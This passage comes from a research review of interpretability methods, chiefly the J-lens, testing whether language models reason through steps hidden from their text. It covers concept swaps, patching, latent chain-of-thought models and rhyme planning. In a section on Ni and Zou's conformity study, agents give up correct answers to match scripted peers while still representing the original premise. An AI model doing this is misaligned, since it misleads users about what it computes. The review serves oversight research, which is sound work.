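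The no-instruction prompts, however, didn't mention the subject. When the prompt merely named it, the target appeared in the readout on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only slightly. Telling the model not to think about the subject produced about the same rate as merely naming it, though calling the subject irrelevant to the task reduced the rate considerably. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the middle layers can hold content unrelated to the output, but much weaker evidence that the model puts it there deliberately.

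When the model received two silent tasks at once, two subjects, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict (46% against 53%). A subject and a calculation mostly appeared at different tokens. Where one was in the top ten, the other was there only 9% of the time, against 29% by chance. Priming doesn't obviously explain this difference, because if the readout only reflected words in the prompt, there would be little reason for a calculation to displace a subject.

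In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues held the input text fixed and told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python. They did the same for three other properties, such as tense. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the readout by several standard deviations. They also built a probe for the property itself and removed the part that overlapped with the lens directions. The instruction barely moved this probe, whereas text that actually had the property moved it by three to six standard deviations. "Python" in a readout may therefore reflect what the model was told to imagine, even though its encoding of the code is largely unchanged.

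### One passage, two questions

The earlier example in which "past" was missing from the readout comes from an experiment with two questions about the same passage. The model had to either predict the next word, which required using some property of the text, or name that property. For a passage whose next word should be an adjective, Sonnet 4.5 continued with "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout. When the model was asked for the part of speech instead, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for dialect, register, grammatical number and tone.

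The passage is identical for both questions, so its words can't explain the difference. But the output also changes, from "adjective" for one question to "unacceptable" for the other, so the word in the readout may be an early form of the answer. This is weaker evidence of hidden content than the copying experiment, even though the input is better controlled.

A variant avoids the problem by using the character count, which doesn't appear in the readout when the model is only continuing a passage. Numbers appeared at twenty positions when the model had to state the line width and answered "46", and at even more positions when it had to give only the number's first letter and answered "F". Predicting the output would explain the numbers before "46", but it doesn't easily explain why they were more frequent when the model never wrote a number.

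### Agents that give in to a majority

Ni and Zou applied the idea to social pressure in *Silent Dissent*. They had language models take part in a scripted group discussion to find out what remains inside a model that gives up a correct answer because everyone else disagrees.

Their attempt to read the abandoned answer directly failed. On multiple-choice questions, a coordinator told each agent to report a letter that differed from the agent's own answer. At a layer chosen in advance, the readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Since the method couldn't detect a disagreement created on purpose, they couldn't use it to show that an agent had changed its mind. They looked for an unstated premise instead.

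An agent first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The bridge between the Sagrada Familia and the answer is Spain, which nobody mentions. Scripted peers then unanimously give a wrong answer that belongs to another fact, such as Rome, and the agent has to complete the statement again. Ni and Zou decoded the last token before the second answer and looked for the original bridge. They used only facts the model knew, 3% to 9% of those available, and only agents whose first answer was right.

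The score is hit@100 for the original bridge minus hit@100 for a control entity, averaged over the chosen layers. The control is the bridge of an unrelated fact of the same type and never appears in the discussion. Ni and Zou registered the layers, types of fact and hypotheses in advance, and no bridge from the development data appeared in the test.

The table shows the results for agents that gave in to three peers. The last two columns come from repeats in which a placeholder hid the agent's first answer, or in which the agent had never given one.

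| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens, first answer hidden | J-lens, no first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

An agent's first answer, "Madrid", normally stays in the conversation, so "Spain" could simply come from there. The repeats hid that answer, and the bridge was still readable in all four models, so they must be able to get it from the question. The columns aren't directly comparable, because hiding the answer also changed which agents gave in. In Qwen3.5-4B, the share that gave in rose from 8% to 89%.

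In a further control on development data, a coordinator required agents to give their peers' answer whatever they believed. Although nobody had tried to persuade the agents, the score for the original bridge fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to at most 0.04 in the other models. An agent that already has an answer to give may not work out its own at all, so Llama's earlier score of 0.03 doesn't show that its agents had dropped the premise.

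The results are good evidence against the simplest kind of output anticipation, because the agent is about to give the peers' answer, and that wouldn't make the original bridge more prominent than the control. But the bridge was still among the top 100 tokens in the last layer more often than the control entity, so it isn't entirely absent from the output distribution. Ni and Zou didn't match or condition on that distribution, so they haven't shown that the middle layers contain information about the bridge that the output lacks.

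The size of the effect also depends on the cutoff. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other three models. Without a cutoff, the J-lens ranked the original bridge above the control in all four models, but the logit lens did about as well in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma. There is therefore stronger evidence that the bridge is present than that the J-lens is needed to find it.

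Association is a more serious alternative, and the study's data suggest how large its effect can be. Ni and Zou also looked for the bridge to the peers' wrong answer, another entity that nobody had mentioned. It scored 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. In most of these cases, the answer didn't determine the bridge. The Sagrada Familia example isn't typical, because in three of the models no agent gave in on a question about capitals. Most cases involved people and universities, for example a person's city of birth as the bridge to a country. If the peers say "Japan", many cities would fit, so a particular city can rank high only because it is associated with Japan. In Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, such associations scored nearly as high as the original bridge, which scored 0.22 and 0.24. Only Qwen3.5-4B showed a large difference. A better control would be an entity linked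 to the same person that isn't the bridge, such as a city where they worked.

Another weakness is that Ni and Zou decoded the last token, where a readable hidden concept may be left over from earlier computation and not used for the answer. Shalev Merin studied similar questions about capitals in Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token, a simple classifier identified the unstated country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onward, but replacing the whole residual stream at that token had no effect on the answer through layer 20. The model used the country earlier, at the name of the city.

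Ni and Zou ran an exploratory intervention at that token. Adding the original bridge's lens direction restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for a control bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 19% and 9%. Adding the bridge direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction for the answer itself worked in all four models. They chose the best intervention strength afterwards, so these figures are probably optimistic. They describe the bridge as a represented premise, not a belief, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. In Qwen3.5-4B, an agent can agree with the majority while still representing the premise of its old answer. For the other models, I think a related association could explain much of the result.

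### Probes and correlated features

Researchers faced a similar problem with trained probes before the J-lens existed. A flexible probe can learn a task itself, so high accuracy needn't mean the model represents anything relevant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on meaningless labels. In a control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random tag, which the probe can only memorise. Selectivity is accuracy on the actual task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

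*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve these control tasks, because each word always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. The probes' accuracy on the control task dropped sharply on a model with random weights, so control accuracy must depend on the representations too.

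Control tasks also don't test whether a probe is detecting the upcoming output. A probe for "spider" could have excellent selectivity and still work by detecting the upcoming "8". The J-lens isn't trained on concept labels, so it can't memorise them, but its readouts can still reflect correlated features.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, approach these correlations from the opposite direction. Their encoding probe predicts the model's activations from a set of known features. Its error is the unexplained variance, UV = 1 − R², the share of the variation in the activations that the features fail to predict. Removing one feature and fitting the probe again gives that feature's contribution beyond all the others:

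contribution of Z = UV(all features except Z) − UV(all features)

How much a feature contributes to the reconstruction can differ a great deal from how easily it can be decoded. In a version of the speech model wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. In the text model BERT, grammatical features contributed even when the probe already had the words, so grammar wasn't just a by-product of vocabulary.

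For hidden reasoning, the regression's features would be the words of the prompt, the output distribution, the continuation and the intermediate. The prompts have to vary these separately, as the two-by-two design does for the intermediate and the answer. If every spider prompt has the answer 8 and every other prompt has a different answer, the regression cannot separate "spider" from "8", and removing either one alone does not worsen the fit.

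The encoding probe may miss nonlinear relationships because Shen and colleagues used a linear regression, and the contributions it measures depend on which features they included and how many dimensions each one had. A feature that explains little of the variance may also matter a lot to the model's computation. In Sonnet 4.5, a few lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance, although two-hop reasoning depends heavily on such directions.

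## Testing whether the decoded concept is used on the way to the answer

"Spider" also appears in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. In *J-Space* (2026), an independent walk-through of the J-lens, the prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The readout ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, then "legs" and "claws" at later layers. A fixed-output control could show that this readout depends on the animal and not on the upcoming "eight", but not that the model uses the animal to produce "eight".

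To test whether a model uses a decoded concept to reach its answer, researchers change that single concept inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match. Even a better lens wouldn't replace this test. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* describes the J-lens readout as an expectation over anticipated future readouts, and an average over many texts doesn't show what a vector does in any one of them. Removing the ten most active lens directions reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero in Sonnet 4.5, but an edit that broad can't show which concept mattered.

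### Exchanging two concepts

The usual edit is the coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the residual stream. For "spider" and "ant" it has four steps:

1. Take the lens directions v_s for "spider" and v_t for "ant" at one layer, and make them the two columns of a matrix V.
2. Compute the coordinates c = V†h, where h is the residual stream and V† = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the pseudoinverse of V. These are the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to h.
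3. Exchange the two entries of c, and call the result σ(c).
4. Replace h with h + αV(σ(c) − c), where α is 1 for a swap of ordinary strength.

Whatever in h is at right angles to both directions stays the same.

The pseudoinverse matters because the directions for related words overlap. Suppose the directions for "spider" (v_s) and "ant" (v_t) each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.5, and that h has an inner product of 4.5 with v_s and 3 with v_t. The coordinates are then 4 and 1, because 4 + 0.5·1 = 4.5 and 0.5·4 + 1 = 3. Two thirds of the inner product with v_t comes from its overlap with v_s. The swap subtracts 3v_s from h and adds 3v_t, which leaves coordinates of 1 and 4.

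Gurnee and colleagues made this edit at every token position of the spider prompt, and Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They then tested 50 two-hop prompts, each time swapping the true intermediate for a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement, which happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 70% is about 56% to 81%, so the difference between Haiku and the larger models is uncertain. But all three rates are far above what a random disturbance would produce, since it would rarely make one particular wrong answer the most likely.

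Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often on all three models. Barez and colleagues consider those two lenses largely useless for interventions.

A swap can fail even when the model uses the concept, because the lens direction may not match the model's representation of it. The mismatch is worst for names that span several tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, doesn't change the answer, but swapping the template lens's directions for the full names changes it to "German".

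### Whether "spider" already contains the "8"

The main objection to these results is that the direction for "spider" may already have some of the answer mixed into it. Anything that makes a model more likely to write "spider", such as a mention of eight legs, could contribute to that direction. Write u for the pure direction of each concept, and suppose that

v_spider = u_spider + ε·u_8 and v_ant = u_ant + ε·u_6

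The swap adds a multiple of

v_ant − v_spider = (u_ant − u_spider) + ε(u_6 − u_8)

The last term pushes the answer from 8 to 6 directly.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediates ("spider" and "ant") or the answers ("8" and "6") on the same prompts, over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only through a leaked answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier than the answer swap. They conclude that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

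The same comparison bears on Nanda's suggestion that a model might get from champagne to Paris through a general direction for Frenchness, without identifying France as a step. Let f and j be general directions for Frenchness and Japaneseness. If "France" is f plus a direction for countries, and "Paris" is f plus a direction for capitals, and Japan and Tokyo follow the same pattern, then

v_Japan − v_France = j − f = v_Tokyo − v_Paris

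Both swaps would then push the residual stream in the same direction, so they should be about equally effective at every layer. On Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap was clearly more effective in the middle layers, so Nanda thinks the Frenchness account is unlikely there. But in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. For those prompts, the swap isn't evidence that the model identified the country first. A median over many prompts doesn't show what happened on any one of them, so a claim about a particular prompt requires testing both swaps on that prompt.

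The timing test has a weakness because a coordinate swap exchanges whatever amounts are present. In a layer where neither "8" nor "6" is active, the answer swap changes almost nothing. A "spider" swap in the same layer is a large edit and would also carry any leaked "8". The intermediate swap could therefore work earlier just because it is larger. Repeating the comparison with edits of equal size would remove this doubt.

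Gurnee and colleagues also built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the residual stream over prompts with different clues to the same intermediate and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Varying the questions dilutes a leaked answer, because "8" is correct for only one of them. They split the resulting vector into a lens part, made from 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance. They swapped each part separately across 90 two-hop prompts.

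| What they swapped | Share of answers that followed |
|---|---|
| The intermediates' own lens directions | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

So a small part of the representation has most of the effect. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the rest has its effect mainly because later layers use it to rebuild the concept in the lens directions. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model computes with. It is weaker evidence against the leak objection, because the 25 directions may not all correspond to the intermediate concept. For example, the lens part for China could include the direction for "Beijing".

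### Arithmetic in the right order

Arithmetic gives a better test because the steps have known values and a fixed order. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the intermediate values 21 and 42 appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

All three numbers rise together in the J-lens ranking through the early part of the middle band. They separate at around layer 71 (on the depth scale from 0 to 100), where 21 reaches the top. The number 42 reaches it about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

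To check this order without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues used activation patching, which inserts activity from other runs of the model. Let μ_v be the average residual stream over many prompts in which the first sum equals v. They added μ_v − μ_21 to the residual stream at a single layer and measured

logit(answer implied by v) − logit(49)

where a logit is a token's score before the softmax. When the difference rises above zero, the model prefers the implied answer. Patching the first sum had this effect around layer 71 and none at earlier or later layers. Patching the product worked around layer 79, and patching the final value worked only in the last few layers.

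The patch for 21 stops working after layer 71, as we'd expect if the model has already used the 21 by then. If the patch worked through a leaked answer, it should still work near the output, where the patch for 49 does. Nanda notes that sampling only some layers may make the bands look sharper than they are, but considers the agreement between two separate methods strong evidence.

The swaps on Sonnet 4.5 for the same sum are harder still to explain by a leak.

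| Swap | Answer that should follow |
|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

Each swap made the implied answer the model's top prediction. The first two swaps both insert 63 but produce different answers, depending on which step it replaces. A fixed trace of 70 or 133 in the direction for 63 couldn't explain this difference. The later layers must therefore use the intermediates, applying a different operation to each.

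In the same sum, the lens also decodes numbers that the model doesn't seem to use. "Seventeen" was readable as an input to the first addition, but swapping 17 or 4 for another number had essentially no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first addition takes place outside the lens directions and only its result enters them. The 2 never appeared alone, perhaps because the model had already combined it with the multiplication sign into "doubled".

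In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between two letters. The prompt included a history of choices ending in A and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that fit the outcome was prominent in the readout. Swapping the two strategies' directions changed the answer from A to B after a happy outcome and from B to A after a sad one. The word "switch" has no natural link to the letter B, so a leak is less plausible here than for spiders and eight. It would be less plausible still if the same swap led to A after a history ending in B.

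### One edit, many questions

If the model has a general representation of a concept, the same edit to it should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and in each case made the same edit, replacing the representation of France with that of China. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, sometimes for months, rarely for animals and never for numbers. Doubling the change (α = 2) raised the total to 101. *J-Space* reasonably treats this as evidence that the model reuses the concept, but not that swapping the concept gives perfect control over the answer.

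These prompts contain the word "France", so the experiment tests whether the model reuses a representation, not whether it takes hidden intermediate steps. A shared direction also explains the country results best. If "France" and "Paris" share a direction for Frenchness, "China" and "Beijing" will share one for Chineseness, and adding that direction to a question about capitals or continents could give the right answer for China in each case.

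Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak. Gurnee and colleagues measured a concept's strength by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's lens direction, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the lens directions, or its representation of them may not match the directions for words like "four". Swaps of 21 and 42, which the model had to compute, did succeed, so the 0 of 48 result doesn't show that number directions never matter.

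### Present but unused

A decoded concept can be correct and stay in the readout throughout a task without contributing to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short prose passages, including one in Spanish, that never name their own language. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to do several things with each passage and, across the tokens of the question, swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language.

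| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after Spanish → French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

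In the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. If the model had compared that sentence with the label "French", it should have missed the change. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in every task. The swap changed the answer on nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or recall something about it, but had almost no effect on the other two tasks.

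The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see a parallel between this result and the human brain, where routine processing can continue without conscious access. The result also means that decoding "Spanish" from the middle layers is no evidence that the model is using that label to write Spanish. But the swap covered only the question, so the model could still recognise the language from the words of the passage while it wrote. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a "Spanish" direction within the passage helps the model continue it.

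The line-width experiment shows the reverse case, in which the model uses a quantity that the readout doesn't contain. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing the passage, replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model had to report the width, the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65, and it changed the reported first letter of the width from "F" to "S". Dehaene and Naccache interpret this as information passing from an automatic to an accessible form when the task requires it. The first-letter answer is the most useful here because the model never writes a number but still depends on one in the lens directions.

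### An injected word and the urge to say it

Every lens direction makes its word more likely on average, so an edit might only make the model more likely to say that word. Gurnee and colleagues checked this in the experiment with the injected "lightning". They first told the model that half the trials would contain an implanted thought, then added a lens direction at every token of the message containing the question, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the thought about?"

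A position control looked for the word at every other point in the model's reply, and "lightning" didn't appear before the report was due. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials, and stronger injections generally moved it further up the output ranking. The model therefore retrieves the concept from the earlier message when a report requires it, and the direction doesn't constantly push the model towards the word.

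The control is weaker than it looks, because "lightning" rarely fits grammatically in the middle of a phrase such as "I detect an injected". A slight bias toward the word could go unnoticed until the sentence needed a noun. A stricter test would ask the model to name something unrelated in the same reply, such as any fruit or piece of furniture.

Another experiment more clearly separates representing a concept from outputting it. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implies France without naming it. Sonnet 4.5 had to name either the country described or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the implied concept from early or late layers of the middle band, on 63 items that the model got right without this intervention.

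Removing the "France" direction late made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if the direction prepares the output. Removing it early hardly affected naming, but when the model was supposed to avoid saying "France", it wrongly did so about five times as often. Removing an equal amount of another country's direction had a much smaller effect. This shows that in the early part of the band, the model uses its representation of France to avoid saying the word. If the direction only anticipated the output, removing it should have made the word less likely.

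### Models that take their steps in vectors

Some researchers train models to carry out intermediate steps without writing them down. Coconut and CODI are two such methods. The model takes the vector from the end of one step, sometimes transforms it, and feeds it back in as the next input:

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here h_t is the vector at step t, and g is the transformation. The model produces ordinary text only after a fixed number of these latent steps. Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning with latent steps during training, whereas CODI trains the model to match the internal state of a version that writes out its reasoning. A number decoded from a latent step looks like direct evidence of hidden reasoning, because the model writes nothing at that point.

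Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this on versions of GPT-2 small, including CODI, which feeds vectors back into the model as latent steps. They decoded these steps with the unembedding and counted matches with the steps of a correct written solution. They also trained a control model with learned filler tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. Overall, the control matched the correct steps more often than CODI did. The control may still compute those steps somewhere, so the readouts aren't necessarily spurious, but they can't be evidence that the feedback loop does the reasoning.

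They then removed all the latent steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on school maths problems and on a task that requires following links in a graph.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, steps removed | Maths | Maths, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
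| Filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the graph task, Coconut's readouts looked like a search, with probability spreading over several candidate nodes and then concentrating on those that lead to the target. But Coconut did equally well without the latent steps. In maths, it relied heavily on them, while the version with the altered training order did better without them.

A model that can manage without its latent steps might still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran the models on a problem with a different answer and restored activity from the original run at selected positions. On the graph task, restoring the latent steps did not recover the original answer at all. In maths, restoring all the latent steps together had the largest effect of any intervention in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. They conclude that a model's use of its latent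 steps is a matter of degree.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six latent steps to zero at a time, in models with up to four billion parameters. This changed roughly 10–20% of the answers to maths problems in several models, and mostly under 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Stronger models were less sensitive. In written reasoning, changing one step mainly affected the next, but the effects of changing a latent step often bypassed the next step and appeared in later ones, sometimes directly in the last. A decoded list of numbers in the right order therefore doesn't establish that each one led to the next. A vector of zeros is also an unusual input, so some answers may have changed because it disrupted the model, not because a particular value was lost.

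Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every intermediate is known. They trained a three-layer CODI model to compute

s_1 = x_1, s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 7 · 3 + 1 = 22, and the answer is 22 · 4 + 1 = 89, minus 50, which is 39. The intermediate value was readable at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The researchers then changed the second input and patched in activity from the original run, one position at a time. Patching the marker before the first latent step restored accuracy completely. Patching the first step restored it to about 80% and patching the second to about 70%, but patching later steps did not restore it at all.

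So the intermediate stayed readable at positions where restoring it made no difference, much as Shalev Merin found for unstated countries at the last token of a prompt. Redundancy may explain part of this. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one of the latent steps, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. Patching a single step may fail because the others still contain the wrong value.

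With four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediates were readable, even in problems with 31 operations. This may be because many steps lose information. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, gives the same result for ten different values of s, so most of the earlier history no longer matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information, so the model can often get the answer from the last few inputs. When Liang and Pan used prime moduli such as 41, where no step loses information, accuracy dropped sharply and the late intermediate was no longer readable. An intermediate that a person would write down may therefore be missing from a readout because the model can get the answer without it.

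In soft thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, with no special training, takes a mixture of its possible next tokens as its next input instead of a single token. This input is Σ p_i e_i, where p_i is the probability of token i and e_i is its embedding. Supporters hoped this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared predictions from such mixtures with predictions from their individual tokens over nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B, an open model. The mixture's predictions were nearly identical to those from its most probable token alone.

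Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to mixtures with 60% of one token and 40% of another. The continuations of both tokens became more visible over the first two or three layers, after which the 60% token's continuation took over and the other faded. Someone who looked only at those early layers would see both lines of thought and wrongly conclude that the model pursues both. On eight benchmarks, plain soft thinking averaged two to six percentage points below ordinary sampling in the three models tested.

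### How strong the case for hidden steps is

Large language models take some reasoning steps that never appear in their text, and the J-lens can find them. The arithmetic problem in the Claude models is the most convincing case. It would be easy to add a control that keeps the answer fixed and changes the intermediate values, since (10 + 5) × 3 + 4 also equals 49 but has intermediate values of 15 and 45.

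The two-hop evidence is good for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in general, but weaker for any single prompt, because about 30% of swaps fail and some successful ones may work through a shared direction such as Frenchness. The evidence is also less consistent in open models. Some of the Qwen prompts can't separate the intermediate concept from the answer, and adding the bridge direction in Ni and Zou's conforming agents had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

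Most decoded words never get such a test, and even an accurate readout can fail it. Changing "Spanish" had almost no effect when Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue the passage. Changing "seventeen" in the sum or the later copies of 22 in CODI also had almost no effect. An auditor who finds a suspicious word in a middle layer should therefore conclude only that the model represents it. The auditor should call it a reasoning step only after swapping it on that same prompt changes the outcome in the predicted way, at layers where swapping the answer itself does not yet work.

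## Planned words and English as a working language

Just before Sonnet 4.5 writes the second line of a couplet, the J-lens can detect the rhyming word that will end the line. When the model is about to answer a question in Chinese, the J-lens can detect the same answer in English. Both words predict the output, the rhyme several words early and the English answer in translation. But researchers have drawn the stronger conclusions that the model composes the line to lead to the rhyme and that it works in English whatever language it is writing in.

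### Rhymes that appear before their line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the plan?*, 2026). The researchers also inserted unrelated words, such as "green", in 25 poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. However, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

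*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has a similar example from Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens directions for "fight" and "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because, if "fight" were only a forecast, the swap might change the last word but should not change the word before it.

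The example has two weaknesses. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every position, including the one where the model chose "morning", so the example doesn't show that the model settled on a rhyme at the line break and kept to it. Limiting the swap to the line break would address this. Also, because "morning light" is a common phrase, the direction for "light" might directly make "morning" more likely, much as the direction for "spider" might contain some "8". Blocking the direct route to the output would address this second problem.

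### Prepared or left behind by accident

Future words can be readable in a vector without any planning. In the Future Lens study, Pal and colleagues tested this by taking the single vector at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserting it at the end of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about". If the vector contains the continuation, the model should now produce "New York City".

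With ordinary prompts, GPT-J reproduced the second token of the original continuation in at most 21% of cases. The best result, 48%, came from a prompt trained for the purpose, which did nearly as well for the third and fourth tokens. These figures probably overstate how much the vector contains, because when the model had to produce "York", for example, "New" was already in its input. The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which may be easier than average.

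To predict "New" in this example, a model has to work out that the answer is New York, which also gives it "York" without extra computation. "York" is therefore a breadcrumb rather than something pre-cached for later use.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* uses myopic training to distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching. This training stops errors at later positions from influencing what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. A myopic model can still use its vectors from earlier positions, but it isn't trained to prepare them for later use. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to reach that performance without pre-caching.

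In an artificial task, an ordinary two-layer network computed values before it needed them. It received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to add up the sines of the previous ten, and it computed each sine as the number arrived. Its error was below 0.1 in every version of the task, while the myopic network's was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

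On ordinary text, a GPT-2-sized model did almost as well without preparing for later tokens. Myopic training raised its loss, the average −log probability of the correct next token, only from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training raised the loss more in larger ones.

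How much worse myopic models perform also depends on the text and the training setup. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger difference, 2.53 against 3.29, although the myopic models represented grammar about as well.

For a finished model, they propose a test that doesn't require retraining. Remove a direction w at position i and let d_j be the resulting change in the prediction of token j, measured as a KL divergence. Then compute

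Q(w) = Σ_{j>i+1} d_j / d_{i+1}

A high Q means the direction matters more for later tokens than for the next one. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, directions with unusually high or low values were more often related to code and other formal text. One could also compute Q for a decoded rhyme, but a high value wouldn't be enough to call the rhyme a plan, because removing "fight" might change only the end of the line and none of the words leading up to it.

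### Testing for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce the planned word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent the answer. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so "Austin" did not shape the words before it.

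Changed wording alone isn't enough for backward planning, because almost any disturbance can change a few words. Suppose a model writes the words c before its rhyme w, and an edit that replaces w with w′ leads it to write c′ instead. If the rhyme shaped the line, then

P(w′ | c′) > P(w′ | c)

should hold once the edit is off and the first line is hidden. For example, "light" should be more likely after "Prepared to face the morning" than after "Prepared to face the coming".

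Some open models show evidence of planning over short distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Using transcoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into separate features, they found features for the planned noun. Removing these features made the correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold helped on prompts the model had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

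To check for a direct effect on the output, Hanna and Ameisen then strengthened the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the planned noun must work largely through other features, including ones that promote "an". The same check on "fight" and "light" would show whether "morning" depends on further computation.

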